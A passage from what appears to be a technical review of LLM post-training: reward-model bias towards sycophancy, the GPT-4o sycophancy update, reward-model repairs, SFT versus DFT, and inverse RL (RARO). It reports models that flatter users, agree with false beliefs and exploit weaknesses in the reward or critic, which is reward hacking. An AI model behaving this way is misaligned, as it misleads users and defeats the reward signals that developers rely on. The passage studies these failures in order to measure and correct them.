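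Raters who favour agreement will reward it for users on both sides of a debate, so a dataset balanced between opposing views can still teach a model to agree with users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception is likely to mark down an answer that corrects it.

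### The same bias without training the policy

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. It draws $N$ answers from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. If answers that agree with the user always score above corrections, the user sees a correction only when all $N$ answers are corrections. With $N=4$ and the same starting model, the chance is $0.7^4\approx0.24$, so 76% of the returned answers agree, the same share as after RL at $\beta=0.25$. With $N=16$, 99.7% agree.

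Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for this method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=N\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking enters, so the size of the lead is irrelevant. If nothing else separated the answers, a bonus of 0.01 for agreement would do as much damage as a bonus of 0.5.

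Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum as RLHF, so it has the same bias. Changing the algorithm can affect how quickly and how far a bias grows, but it does not remove the bias from the labels.

### Measurements and the GPT-4o update

The general problem was known before this theorem. In 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed how optimising a proxy reward can eventually make the true outcome worse, and in 2023 Gao and colleagues studied this effect in reward models, calling it over-optimisation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a severe recent case in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They trained a policy on maths against InfoRM, an earlier reward model designed to filter out irrelevant information. InfoRM picked the better of two answers 66% of the time, close to the 68% of a standard reward model. But the policy's accuracy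 on test problems fell from 67% to 48%, while a policy trained against the standard model stayed at 68%. InfoRM is a rival to the method that Yang and colleagues propose, so they may have tuned it less carefully, and a better-tuned run might have lost less accuracy.

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, for a bias towards sycophancy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each question. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. This share was similar for reward models from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On the remaining prompts, the correcting answers had the higher average reward, which fits the finding that the pressure towards sycophancy is local.

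They then ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, sycophancy increased with $N$, and on the others it decreased. The same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so this mainly confirms that its preference for or against agreement carries over from one model's answers to another's. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. The agreeing answers behind the 30–40% figure came from a prompt that asked for support, so part of their lead may be due to a warmer or more assertive style.

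A stricter test by Fein and colleagues gives similar results. They kept only questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 language models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger scale and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

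The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

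The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation. But the update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

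It does show why a biased reward can get through testing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. The metrics for such trials include thumbs ratings, so the test shared a source of bias with the training. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. A sycophantic model will therefore tend to pass a trial based on what users like.

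### Repairing the reward model

The most direct repair is to subtract the bonus. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It is a penalty on agreement of

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. In the muscle example this is $0.25\times\log e^2=0.5$, exactly the unearned bonus, and agreement returns to the original 30%. To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and needs a reliable detector of agreement. The policy may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the correction.

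Other repairs change what the reward model can learn. Li, Cheng and colleagues add a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal state to predict, for instance, which of two answers was longer. They train the reward model to predict people's choices while making the classifier fail. To test this on formatting, they added pairs of answers with the same content, in which the version in bold type or in a list was marked as better. These pairs made up only about 2% of the data, but a standard reward model then chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. With the classifier, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Naturally occurring length bias was much harder to remove, with the length correlation falling only from 0.533 to 0.468. Even so, policies trained with the repaired reward averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks, against 63.3% with a widely used public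 reward model.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming each bias in advance with a method called CausalRM. It splits the reward model's internal state into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. An adversary tries to predict people's choices from the other part, and training removes whatever helps it, so that the useful information ends up in the part that determines the reward. They tested this by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. On test data containing the phrase, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with normal training, while CausalRM lost 1.7. However, the phrase only announces a response, so it is easier to separate from the content of an answer than agreement with a false claim would be.

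Fein and colleagues remove length bias from a reward model by editing its internal states. They average the states over verbose answers and over concise ones, take the difference as a "length direction", and delete that component from every state before computing the reward. The same procedure works for hedging and for the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on a general benchmark falls only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method fails for sycophancy because it can't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. In these models, agreement and useful judgement seem to share the same direction.

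Developers can also adjust the training data, for example by reweighting individual training pairs as in *Patterning in Practice*. Written principles don't always solve the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model made choices by following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, but a reward fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### When one bias replaces another

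A fix can reduce the bias it targets and still make the model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The table compares runs without the penalty to runs with the strongest penalty.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
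| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The runs without the penalty kept the starting model's confidence and accuracy, so RL alone didn't cause the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already favour answers that sound sure. Their data are convincing evidence that the penalty had harmful side effects, but weaker evidence for this explanation, since confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may have left out useful material. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have judged the penalty a success.

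One bias can replace another in this way because biases are correlated. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward that favours brevity may therefore also favour siding with the user, although the length penalty in the GRPO experiment didn't measurably increase sycophancy.

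Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the repair will succeed. With the same reward model, repair and test answers, the repair may succeed, shift the bias elsewhere or remove something useful, depending on which answers the starting policy tends to write. The test scores are the same in every case, so a developer can't use them to tell which outcome has occurred.

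One published length correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, measured over all prompts together. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newest reward models all tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction.

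To check whether a repair has removed a bias or only moved it to another feature, researchers can optimise against the repaired reward, with best-of-N or a short RL run, and then measure several features of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 studies of repairs that they surveyed reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed rather than moved. The recommended test can still miss biases in features that nobody thought to measure.

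### Errors that do no harm

Not every error in a reward needs repair. Shang, Strauss and colleagues argued in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (April 2026) that the effect of an error depends on what the policy is likely to write. In their simplified model of training, an answer's logit, the score that determines its probability, changes at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward). A wrong reward therefore has little effect if the policy almost never gives the answer. It is also usually harmless if it is still below the policy's average, because training then makes the answer less likely anyway.

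Some grading errors help the policy learn. Suppose the best answer gets a reward of 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer gets 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and everything else gets −1. The mediocre answer's logit at first grows about 260 times as fast as the best one's. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, and once nearly every rollout is the same, there is little to learn from. A grader that mistakenly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this. Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier to satisfy, half marks for partial success could lead the model to learn only that one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both.

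This helps explain why a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy will perform. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and tested an accuracy measure that ignores errors likely to be harmless. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

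Sycophancy rarely counts as a harmless error. In the muscle example, answers that agree with the user are common from the start and receive higher reward than average, so training reinforces them immediately. A model that almost never agrees with false claims is better protected, but only for a while, because the guarantee for rare answers covers a fixed amount of training. Longer runs require the answers to be rarer, and the threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

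## Learning from expert demonstrations

A model can learn by copying good answers that experts write. Training then doesn't depend on rare successes or on a grader that the model could exploit, but it still requires the experts' time, and the model copies their errors. The model must also handle situations that the experts never encountered, which is a long-standing objection to imitation.

### How small copying errors add up

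Behaviour cloning, the roboticists' term for plain imitation, trains a learner to predict the action an expert took in each recorded situation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations does the same for text, where the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. During training, the expert wrote all the earlier tokens, but when the model is in use, it predicts each token from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

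If a learner makes a mistake on 1% of steps, only $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of its 100-step runs contain no mistake. An average 100-step run has one bad step if the learner recovers immediately, but about 37 if the mistake leads somewhere that no demonstration covers and the learner never recovers. Without recovery, an average 200-step run has about 114 bad steps. This problem is called compounding error. In the worst case, the number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length, until the learner spends nearly the whole run off course.

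Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

A careful driver never drifts off the road, so recordings of careful driving contain no examples of steering back. With DAgger, the learner drives, and when it drifts, the expert shows how to recover. If recovery is possible, the number of bad steps grows only in proportion to the task's length.

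The drawback is that the expert has to stay available throughout training. Few mathematicians would agree to continue thousands of half-finished, flawed proofs. A stronger model can take the expert's place cheaply, so some methods have a teacher model grade each token of a student's attempt.

The 1% calculation is too pessimistic for models that notice and fix their own mistakes. But a model can learn to do this from demonstrations only if they include mistakes and corrections, which experts usually remove.

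### Imitation as RL with an odd reward

The equivalence between SFT and RL with an exact-match reward suggests another explanation of SFT's weaknesses. Let $p$ be the model's probability of writing the demonstration $y^*$ word for word. A match earns a reward of 1 with a weight of $1/p$, and any other rollout earns nothing. Since a match happens with probability $p$, the policy gradient is

$$p\times\frac{1}{p}\times\nabla_\theta\log p=\nabla_\theta\log p,$$

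which is the SFT update. A demonstration with probability 0.01 therefore has a weight of 100.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame this weight for SFT's poor performance on new problems. They argue that it makes training unstable and makes the model overfit the demonstrations it finds least likely. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the model's own probability for the target, which cancels the weight and leaves a plain reward of 1. A whole response has a minuscule probability, so they apply the correction token by token:

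$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \operatorname{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ means that the update treats the factor as a fixed number. This takes one line of code. Since $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, DFT in effect raises the probability of each target token, while SFT raises its logarithm.

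The diagnosis is less certain than the algebra. The weight of 100 appears only in a hypothetical RL run where the model has to produce the demonstration itself, which it does once in a hundred attempts. In actual SFT, the weight and the rarity have already cancelled, so every demonstration counts once. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the size of the gradient on a target token's logit as $1-p$, which is never more than 1. DFT multiplies this by $p$, which changes which tokens get the largest updates.

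| Model's probability for the target token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates the model most on the tokens it gave the lowest probability, while dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) barely updates it on them. DFT should help when those tokens are quirks of the expert's wording, and hurt when they are what the model needs to learn.

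Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked maths solutions. The table gives average accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

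SFT reduced the larger Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. DFT's lead over SFT was largest on the models that specialise in maths, which makes sense if DFT mainly strengthens abilities a model already partly has.

A later comparison found a much smaller lead for DFT over SFT. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the same collection and tested it on MATH, a large set of competition problems. DFT scored 64.4% and SFT 60.7%. Wu and colleagues had reported a similar 64.9% for DFT on a 500-problem subset of MATH, but only 43.8% for SFT. The two teams also got different scores for the untrained model, so their test conditions differed, but much of DFT's original lead may come from a weak SFT baseline.

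DFT can also reduce accuracy outside maths. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. Average accuracy on three medical tests was 31.4% before training, 33.4% after SFT and 29.2% after DFT. The paper attributes the drop under DFT to a feedback loop. DFT gives most weight to examples that already have high probability under the model, and training raises that probability further. The model then concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and drifts further from its original state.

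Their fix adds a small KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and accuracy rose to 42.0%. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0%, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. On maths, the anchored version beat DFT with 10,000 and 100,000 examples and was slightly behind with 30,000. But in Gan and colleagues' tests, it did well on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and fell below ordinary SFT on several benchmarks with the smaller one. Rankings of these methods from a single setup are therefore not very reliable.

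Other papers question whether reweighting is the right approach. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that DFT does better than SFT when the data are too hard for the amount available, but has limited ability to fit very complex data. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) argues that a weight only makes imitation stronger or weaker. If the expert wrote "therefore" where "so" would have worked equally well, neither SFT nor DFT gives the model any signal that "so" was also acceptable.

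Gan and colleagues keep SFT's full update for tokens above a probability threshold and apply DFT's reduction only to tokens below it. They reached 70.5% on MATH with the small Qwen model, but their method also trains on a stronger model's solutions and on the small model's own graded attempts, so it needs a reward as well as demonstrations.

### Does imitation only memorise?

DFT was a response to the widely repeated claim in the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions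 during training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

All runs started from the same fine-tuned model and continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute. The table shows the share of card puzzles solved and the share of navigation steps that were correct under the new rules.

| Task under new rules | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
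|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The same pattern held for changes in appearance. When the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, RL raised the success rate from 23.6% to 41.2% and SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

SFT's losses are more striking than RL's gains. The starting model could already navigate with "left" and "right" in four steps out of five, and SFT destroyed this ability. RL mostly reweights answers that the model already gives, so it may simply have done less damage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly criticizes many such comparisons for testing whether training preserves old abilities rather than whether it teaches new ones that transfer.

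The RL runs also used a checker that marked each answer right or wrong and let the model try again. On the text version of the card game, runs improved by 6.0 points under the new rule with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one.

Chu and colleagues found that RL still needed supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When they applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model rambled and the checker had no answer it could score. RL also failed to fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

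Several replies argue that the demonstrations were at fault. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the problem to fixed prompts. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore it and still fit the demonstrations. Varying the instructions fixed this, and adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's benchmarks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* likewise notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning.

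Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that RL usually trains on far more data than SFT. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL with eight rollouts per problem raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in maths but worse on the other tasks.

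They then ran SFT on as many correct solutions as the RL run had found, about 39,000, which closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, closed the rest. They suggest that the incorrect attempts helped because these still contain many correct steps.

The variety of solution methods seems to be part of the reason. Hou and colleagues had another model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often on questions outside maths.

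This is good evidence that the SFT loss doesn't inevitably make a model memorise, but much weaker evidence that demonstrations can replace RL, because the best results came from copying a model that had already been through RL. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 90% of the best dataset came from the RL-trained version of the same model and 10% from a stronger one, Qwen3-14B. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 42.6 when trained on a half-and-half mixture, 42.5 with RL, and 39.7 when trained on solutions from Qwen3-14B alone. Text close to what the model would write itself seems to transfer better, even when a stronger model is available to copy.

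Some of the measured "generalisation" may also come from how the models format their answers. One of the twelve tasks is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing would score roughly 10%. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained one 45.7%, and the one fine-tuned on a single Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Bad reasoning is unlikely to push a score that far below guessing, so the grader probably failed to find an answer in most of the fine-tuned model's responses. This task accounts for about three of RL's ten points of average improvement.

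Many developers use SFT first and then RL. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, SFT helps the later RL mainly when the base model is weak, and can hurt when the model is strong. Checkpoints from early in the SFT run are often better starting points for RL than the highest-scoring ones. The survey also describes newer methods that mix SFT and RL. Their reported advantage over SFT followed by RL came from bugs in the training software, and once the bugs were fixed, SFT followed by RL did best.

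### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be close to optimal, then trains the policy on that reward with ordinary RL. As in DAgger, the policy is trained on its own attempts, but no expert has to correct them. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that gives every answer the same score also makes the expert's answers optimal, but it gives the policy no reason to prefer them.

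*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method for data that contain questions and expert answers but no reasoning. SFT can't easily teach reasoning from such data, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it. RARO chooses the reward whose resulting policy makes the expert's answers most likely. Because the reward depends only on the answer, the policy can learn its own reasoning.

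The mathematics starts from the ideal policy for a given reward, which is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If a reward $r_\phi$ has parameters $\phi$, the gradient of the expert answers' log-probability under this policy is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big).$$

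Each update therefore raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's own. When the two are indistinguishable, the terms cancel and the reward stops changing. In practice RARO works like this:

1. **Policy.** The model reads a question, reasons about it and writes an answer. It makes 16 attempts per question.
2. **Critic.** The same model, in a second role, sees one of these answers next to the expert's. It reasons about the pair and then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
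3. **Rewards.** The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0 for picking the policy's. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0 if the critic picks the expert's. On the maths tasks, a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6.
4. **Update.** One GRPO step trains the model in both roles. Half of the critic's cases are new, and half come from a replay buffer that stores all earlier answers.

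The tie option matters most when the policy gets good, because a critic that can't distinguish two answers would otherwise have to guess, giving the policy a random reward. Since a guess earns 0.5 on average and a tie earns 0.55, the critic does best by declaring a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. After about 150 training steps, it declared a tie in roughly 70% of cases.

Cai and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, removing one part of the method at a time. The full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without ties and to 36.9% with a critic that judged each answer alone. It fell to 35.9% with a critic that didn't reason before deciding, because that critic always chose a tie. Without the replay buffer it fell to 35.4%, because the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

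The experiments compared RARO with other methods on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 maths problems. In the poetry task, the model writes a poem from a prompt, and GPT-5 compares it with a published poem. The figures show percentage accuracy for the first two tasks and the percentage of wins over the published poem for the third.

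| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 1.5B | Poetry, 3B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| SFT on expert answers | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with reasoning added by the untrained model | 12.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| DPO, preferring expert answers to the model's own | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
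| RL rewarded by the likelihood of the expert answer | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 7.8 | 17.2 | 25.0 |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – | – | – |

RARO beats every other method without a verifier in every column of the results. It achieves 94% of the verifier's improvement on Countdown, and 60% on DeepMath with the largest model.

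SFT was a weak baseline, though. Cai and colleagues left out the reasoning that comes with DeepMath because RARO doesn't use it, so SFT was trained on answers alone. On Countdown, SFT scored 40.7% whether it had 256 tokens for reasoning or 4,096, so it had evidently learned to answer without reasoning. RARO rose from 33.1% to 61.3% over the same range, so SFT was ahead at 256 tokens. On DeepMath, SFT scored 42.3% and the untrained model 44.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

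On maths, RARO is also closer to using a verifier than the paper's title implies. The "expert answer" in DeepMath is the known correct answer, so a critic given both it and the policy's answer can do well by checking whether the two match, which is roughly what a verifier does. The maths results show that a model can learn to check answers from examples, but they provide little evidence about tasks where good answers don't resemble one another.

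Poetry is such a task. RARO's poems beat the published poems in 25.0% of comparisons, and SFT's did so in 5.9%. But GPT-5 wrote the prompts by describing the published poems, and then judged which poem was better, partly by how well it followed the prompt. This favored the models, because the poets hadn't written to those prompts. An AI judge can also be consistently biased, just as a reward model can, and no people rated the poems. GPT-5 judged both methods, so RARO's lead over SFT is more believable than its win rate against poets. That lead could still be inflated if RARO's poems happen to share features that GPT-5 rates highly.

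The critic is also a learned reward, so it can be biased. It rewards whatever makes an answer look like the expert's, including surface style, and the runs without a replay buffer show that the policy will exploit the critic's weaknesses. Reward models in RLHF usually stay fixed while the policy trains, but the critic keeps learning from the policy's latest answers, so a trick that earns high reward now may stop working later. The critic can't correct the experts, however, so if they flatter their readers, it learns to reward flattery.

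Each RARO training step took 15% longer than a step of RL with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps on Countdown because the critic has to learn first. On poetry, the rewards swung up and down during training. After training, the critic can still help choose among several answers. When it compared 16 answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

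A second method does more to keep the critic from judging style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic on full reasoning instead of final answers. The policy's reasoning counts as a good example if it reaches the same answer as the expert, and expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors counts as a bad one. The critic therefore sees both the expert's and the policy's writing styles among the good and the bad examples. However, the method again relies on a reference answer to sort right from wrong.

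Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, and their method beat SFT in seven of the nine cases. This count is generous because it uses the best of three reward versions in each case. The versions differed in how often the critic gave a score, and more frequent scoring usually led to worse results. On school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% with one score at the end of each solution, 38.4% with a score on every token, and 70.1% with SFT.

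## Fine-tuning on a model's own successes

Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a model often transfers less from them than from text close to its own. If a program can check answers, the model can write its own demonstrations:

1. **Sample.** The model makes several attempts at each problem.
2. **Check.** A verifier marks each attempt right or wrong.
3. **Filter.** The developer keeps the correct attempts and discards the rest.
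4. **Fine-tune.** Ordinary SFT raises the probability of the attempts that remain.
5. **Repeat.** The improved model makes new attempts.

This loop has many names. Dayan and Hinton described the underlying idea in 1997, and roboticists later used it under the name "reward-weighted regression". *STaR* (2022) applied it to step-by-step reasoning in language models. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the almost identical RAFT, and ReST all appeared in 2023, and *Beyond Human Data* simplified ReST into ReST-EM the same year. Researchers who train theorem provers usually call the loop expert iteration and use a proof checker as the filter. The variants differ mainly in which attempts they keep and how often they draw new ones.

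Fine-tuning on a model's own successes avoids the complexity and instability of RL training. Generation and training are separate jobs, the training code is the same as for any SFT run, and the loss is stable. The method doesn't help when the model never earns the reward, because there are no successes to train on, or when the reward is wrong, because the filter keeps the wrong answers. It also still requires all the sampling and checking.

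*STaR* partially solves the first problem. When the model fails, STaR gives it the correct answer, has it write reasoning that leads there, and adds that reasoning to the training set. This works only if somebody knows the answer. The model must also be able to reason a little already. GPT-2, for example, couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

### A lower bound on expected reward

Filtered SFT is closely related to RL, and the derivation takes two lines. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that made the attempts and $r$ a reward that is never negative. The expected reward of the new model is an average over the old model's attempts, reweighted by how much more likely the new model makes each one:

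$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

For any positive number $u$, $u\ge 1+\log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

If the reward is 0 or 1, failures drop out of the right-hand side, leaving the SFT objective on the successes multiplied by the old model's pass rate. Increasing this objective raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

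At $u=1$ the two sides of the inequality have the same value and slope, so the first update is exactly a policy-gradient step. The two sides diverge after that. If a correct answer becomes five times as likely, it contributes 5 to the expected reward but only 2.6 to the bound. If it becomes a hundred times less likely, it contributes 0.01 to the expected reward but −3.6 to the bound. Within a round, filtered SFT therefore keeps the model from losing any of the successes that passed the filter, while RL allows it to lose some in exchange for better ones.

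Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the drawback of this method with two levers. The left lever wins half the time, and the right lever always wins. If a player pulls at random and keeps only the winning pulls, twice as many of them will be on the right lever as on the left. A model trained on these pulls still chooses the left lever a third of the time, so it wins 5/6 of its games, when it could win them all by always choosing the right lever. Each further round of filtering and training doubles the odds of choosing the right lever, so its share of pulls rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and then 8/9.

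In language models, the counterpart of the left lever is bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *STaR* encountered this problem on questions with few possible answers. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average, so a lot of poor reasoning passes the filter. A filter that favours flattering answers likewise multiplies their odds each round.

Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies the loss on each success by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the model in training. The bound becomes tight when $q$ equals the current model. As the model moves towards the right lever, right pulls get more weight, which moves it further, until it always pulls right. But the same feedback can make a model collapse onto a few answers that aren't the best, so in practice the method limits the weights. Zhu and colleagues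 show that DFT amounts to another choice of $q$, so it is prone to the same feedback.

In the main language-model test, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was 64.1%, compared with 60.6%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap is three problems. The solutions came from a different model whose probabilities Qin and Springenberg didn't have, so they used those of their own starting model for $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about learning from a model's own successes.

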